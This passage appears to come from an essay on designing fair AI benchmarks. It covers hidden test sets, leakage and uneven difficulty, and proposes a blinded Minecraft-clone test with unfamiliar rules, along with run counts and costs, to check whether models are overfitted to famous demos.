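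ARC-AGI-3 goes further by hiding most of the test. It has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for ARC Prize's contest. ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, had about ten public tasks for each private one. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 also use mechanics that mostly don't appear in the public ones, so someone who generated thousands of imitations of the public games would be practising for a somewhat different test. They might still benefit from practice at puzzle games in general, and ARC Prize says only that it will discount this benefit as far as it can.

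Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions and a separate private set, described in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors. Scale Labs says the private questions are used to measure periodically whether models have overfitted to the public ones. If, to use invented numbers, a model answered 45% of the public questions and 30% of equally hard private ones, the 15-point gap would suggest that it had learned some of the public answers. The paper also lists separately the models released after the exam, because their developers had access to the questions. One of these, GPT-5, scored 25.3%, compared with 8.5% for the best of the earlier models. Leakage may explain some of that rise, but the separate listing doesn't show how much.

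A secret prompt, such as Willison's flamingo on a unicycle, is the easiest hidden test to write, and it can expose a model that has been trained to draw only one picture. But it usually works only once, and readers have to trust that the tester chose it before seeing what the model could draw.

A tester can remove the need for that trust by publishing a hash of the prompt in advance. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text, and nobody can feasibly find a different text that gives the same code. When the tester later reveals the prompt, anyone can confirm that it hasn't changed. The tester should add random characters to the prompt before calculating the hash, so that a laboratory can't discover the prompt by trying every animal on every vehicle until one combination matches.

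### Objections to hidden tests

Tests often have faults, and outsiders can't inspect a hidden test to find them. OpenAI's engineers could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the tasks. Humanity's Last Exam invited the public to review its questions after their release and report problems. Only ARC Prize and a few partners can check its fully private games.

ARC Prize keeps its games secret but documents its procedure. A score is official only if ARC Prize ran the test itself on hidden tasks. It publishes the software that runs the test, and its results pages include replays of a model's moves. Three academics review the policy but don't check every result. ARC Prize discloses the donations it accepts from AI laboratories and says donors get no access to the hidden tasks. These measures make a dishonest or careless score less likely, but outsiders still have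 to trust that the unseen games are good. A test that becomes public soon after its only use requires less trust, because people can look for faults before they rely on the result.

The leakage objection is harder to answer when the tester wants to reuse the test. ARC Prize requires the companies whose models it tests to agree not to retain the tasks. It also leaves web search off, because a model that searched for a hidden puzzle could put the puzzle on the web. ARC Prize still admits that some leakage is possible over time, so it calls the games "semi-private" and aims to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. Testers could avoid the problem by running models on their own computers, but this would work only for models with published weights, which excludes Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

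New questions also vary in difficulty, even when their designers try to prevent it. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten people who tried one public game finished it, while only six of twelve finished another. Both games met ARC Prize's requirement that at least two people complete a game on their first encounter with it.

ARC Prize has given opposite accounts of how hard its public games are. *ARC-AGI-3* says they are easier than the private ones, but the current testing policy says they are harder than the semi-private ones. In the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official test, which fits the paper. ARC Prize watches the difference between public and semi-private scores for signs of leakage, but nobody can interpret that difference without knowing how large it should be for a model that has seen neither set.

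Uneven difficulty does less harm when every model answers the same questions at the same time. Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page notes that each release fixes the tasks and the scoring, so comparisons within a release are fair. White and colleagues found that their first two updates hardly changed the ranking of models, with a correlation above 0.997 between the rankings before and after each update (1 would be perfect agreement). This is less reassuring because each update kept most of the questions. Average scores fell by about 1.2% over the two updates, a small change that could still mislead someone comparing scores from different releases.

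Humanity's Last Exam tried every proposed question on leading models and generally rejected those they could answer. This made the exam hard, but it also lowered the scores of the models used for screening. A later model with the same ability but different weaknesses would have scored higher. Someone designing an unfamiliar game should therefore not choose rules because they defeat current models. Instead, people can check that the rules are clear and the game is playable.

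### Why prior knowledge has to stay

No test can exclude everything a model has already learned, because even understanding the instructions takes prior knowledge. ARC-AGI's designers have tried harder than most to reduce how much is needed. They allow only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist when something hides them, or the difference between inside and outside. ARC-AGI-3 has no letters, digits or pictures of real things, and doesn't rely on conventions such as green meaning "go". Chollet and colleagues say that children typically acquire core knowledge before the age of four and that all people share it. ARC-AGI-2 nevertheless includes a public training set so that test-takers, including AI systems, can learn whatever core knowledge the puzzles need.

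Humanity's Last Exam takes almost the opposite approach. It is meant to test whether a model has expert knowledge and can use it. One of its questions asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in a hummingbird, which a model can't work out from the concept of an object. The exam needs to exclude only the chance that the model has already seen the question with its answer.

A Minecraft test falls between these two. A model has to know JavaScript, some geometry and what players expect when they click on a block. Removing that knowledge would make the task impossible, and anyone who commissions a game wants a programmer who has it. The test should exclude a stored solution to the whole task but allow the general knowledge a programmer could use to build one. The boundary between the two is not exact, since a library for drawing blocks is more general than a complete clone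 but more specific than geometry. The best a tester can do is choose game rules that public clones rarely combine and say in advance what knowledge the task assumes.

### A fair Minecraft test

The test could use four kinds of game: a Minecraft clone, a dungeon adventure, a castle-defence game and a box-pushing puzzle. All four would be three-dimensional and made of blocks, so that a rule change would cause similar trouble in each. Every game would have an ordinary version and three altered ones. In one, the blocks are hexagonal. In another, the world wraps round, so a player who walks off the eastern edge arrives at the western edge. In the third, any block the player places or moves disappears after a minute.

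Each rule conflicts with a different part of an ordinary Minecraft clone, so a model couldn't satisfy it by changing the textures. The rules already appear in other games. Strategy games often have hexagonal maps, and a ship that leaves the screen in *Asteroids* reappears on the other side.

| Rule | What an ordinary clone would get wrong | What a player could check |
|---|---|---|
| Hexagonal blocks | Each block has eight faces instead of six, and the program can't merge the tops into rectangles | Place a new block against each of a block's six sides |
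| World that wraps round | The noise function gives different heights at the two edges, so the hills don't meet | Stand at one edge and dig a block just across it |
| Blocks that decay | A block may vanish from the screen but still stop the player, or reappear when its chunk reloads | Wait for a block to decay, walk through the gap, then go away and come back |

A real test would need rules that nobody had proposed in public, so these three can only illustrate the method. The tester would first publish a plan that fixed the games, the number of runs, the spending limit and the analysis. After the models came out, several people who hadn't used them would write about 20 rules, and a public draw would choose three so that the tester couldn't pick rules that suited a favourite model. The tester would then run dated versions of all the models within a few days. The companies would receive the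 prompts, but too late to help any model in the test.

Each prompt would describe the game in the same detail and list the functions it had to include, so that players could fairly mark a missing function as a fault. These prompts would be much longer than "make Minecraft", and the test would measure less of how well a model fills in what a user leaves out. Every model would get the same harness and could spend up to $20 per game. If the tester could afford it, a smaller second batch would use the harness that each model's maker recommends. A short extra task for each rule, such as making a bare field of hexagonal blocks, would help distinguish models that can't handle the rule at all from those that can't fit it into a game.

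The tester would count every run. A game that didn't start would score zero, and the tester would repeat a run only if the company's service failed. Afterwards, the tester would publish all the games, their code, the cost of each and the players' records. Anyone who thought a check was unfair could then play the game and judge for themselves.

Two players would try each game for 15 minutes without knowing which model had made it. Their copies would need to omit the model's name, which models sometimes put in a title or comment. The players would carry out ten checks, such as digging, placing a block and trying to walk through a wall. In the altered versions, they would do these where the change mattered, so a model that ignored it and produced an ordinary clone would fail most of the checks. If the players disagreed, a third would decide.

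A separate group could watch short clips and vote on which games looked best. Comparing their votes with the players' records would show how often viewers pick the game that works.

### How many runs it would take

Castillo's study gives an idea of how quickly the number of runs grows. With three drawings of each combination by each model, Castillo spent about $80 and got estimates that were uncertain by about ±0.6 points on average. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of drawings. Cutting ±0.6 to ±0.2, a third of its size, therefore takes 3² = 9 times as much data:

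- 3 × 9 = 27 drawings of each combination by each model
- 48 combinations × 27 drawings × 7 models = 9,072 drawings in total
- $80 × 9 = $720

A tester who cared only about the pelican on a bicycle could get the same precision for less money. The estimate compares four averages for each model: pelicans on bicycles, pelicans on other vehicles, other animals on bicycles, and everything else. Castillo had three drawings per model in the first group and 105 in the last. If drawing quality varies about equally in every combination, those three drawings account for almost three quarters of the uncertainty. About 79 drawings per model in each group would be enough, which is roughly 2,200 in all and would cost about $175.

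The full grid would still be worth the extra $545. More drawings reduce the luck of individual attempts, but a model may also be unusually good at a particular picture for no obvious reason. If GLM-5.2's boost of 0.35 points on the pelican on a bicycle persisted in a larger study, it would be clearly distinguishable from zero. The tester would then want to know whether the model had equally large boosts on pictures that no laboratory would train for, such as a heron on a skateboard, and finding out requires many drawings of every combination.

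The Minecraft test could divide its runs in the more economical way. Each model would make 144 games:

| | Ordinary rules | Unfamiliar rules |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft clone | 36 | 12 with each of three rules (36) |
| Three other games | 12 of each game (36) | 4 of each of nine combinations (36) |

With seven models, that makes 1,008 games, the same as the number of drawings in Castillo's study, but the games would cost far more. The voxel game that Opus 5.5 built for Rašić cost $14, and at that price all 1,008 would cost about $14,000. Playing them would take 504 hours, which would add about $10,000 at $20 an hour. The total of about $24,000 is too much for most people who post demos, but a research group or a large news organisation could afford it.

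The important quantity is how much more a model's score falls on Minecraft than on the other games when the rules change:

*extra drop = (ordinary Minecraft − altered Minecraft) − (other games, ordinary − other games, altered)*

If repeated attempts at the same game typically differ from their average by 20 percentage points, the average of 36 games has a standard error of 20/√36, or about 3.3 points. Combining four such averages doubles this to 6.7, which gives a 95% interval of about ±13 points for each model. If attempts differed by 30 points instead, the interval would be about ±20. A short pilot with older models would show which figure was closer, and the tester could adjust the number of runs before the new models came out.

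### Results for and against Mehta

If Mehta is right, success on the famous task will be a poor guide to success elsewhere. As a hypothetical example, a model might pass 90% of the checks in ordinary Minecraft clones and 45% in altered ones, while its scores on the other games fell only from 70% to 60%. The Minecraft drop would then be 45 − 10 = 35 points larger, far outside the margin of error. If several models showed such drops, and the models that made the best ordinary Minecraft clones were often not the best at the unfamiliar games, the results would strongly support Mehta's argument.

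This pattern would not show that anyone had trained a model specifically for Minecraft demos, because thousands of public clones could produce it without any decision by a laboratory. Viewers would have overestimated the model in either case, which is the part of Mehta's complaint that matters for grading. Hexagonal blocks might also be harder to combine with digging than with a castle-defence game, which would produce an extra drop for every model. That explanation would be less likely if the drop were much larger for some models than for others.

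The clearest evidence against Mehta would be a small extra drop and a similar ranking of models on familiar and unfamiliar games. For example, a model might fall from 90% to 75% on Minecraft and from 85% to 70% on the other games. Both drops are 15 points, so the extra drop is zero. If the models that made the best ordinary clones also did best with hexagonal blocks and worlds that wrap round, the famous demo would be a fair guide to a wider ability, even if laboratories had prepared for it. The tester should compare only models whose scores differ by more than luck would explain, which means at least about nine points with 36 ordinary clones from each model.

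Scores might also fall steeply on every game when the rules changed, with no extra drop for Minecraft. Mehta would then be wrong to single out the famous demo. His broader point could still be right if the models had been trained on ordinary games of all kinds, but the new rules might also just be hard. The short tasks that test each rule alone would help tell these two explanations apart. If a model handled hexagonal blocks on a bare field but not in any complete game, its difficulty would lie in fitting the rule into a larger program, which viewers can't learn from a clip of an ordinary Minecraft clone.
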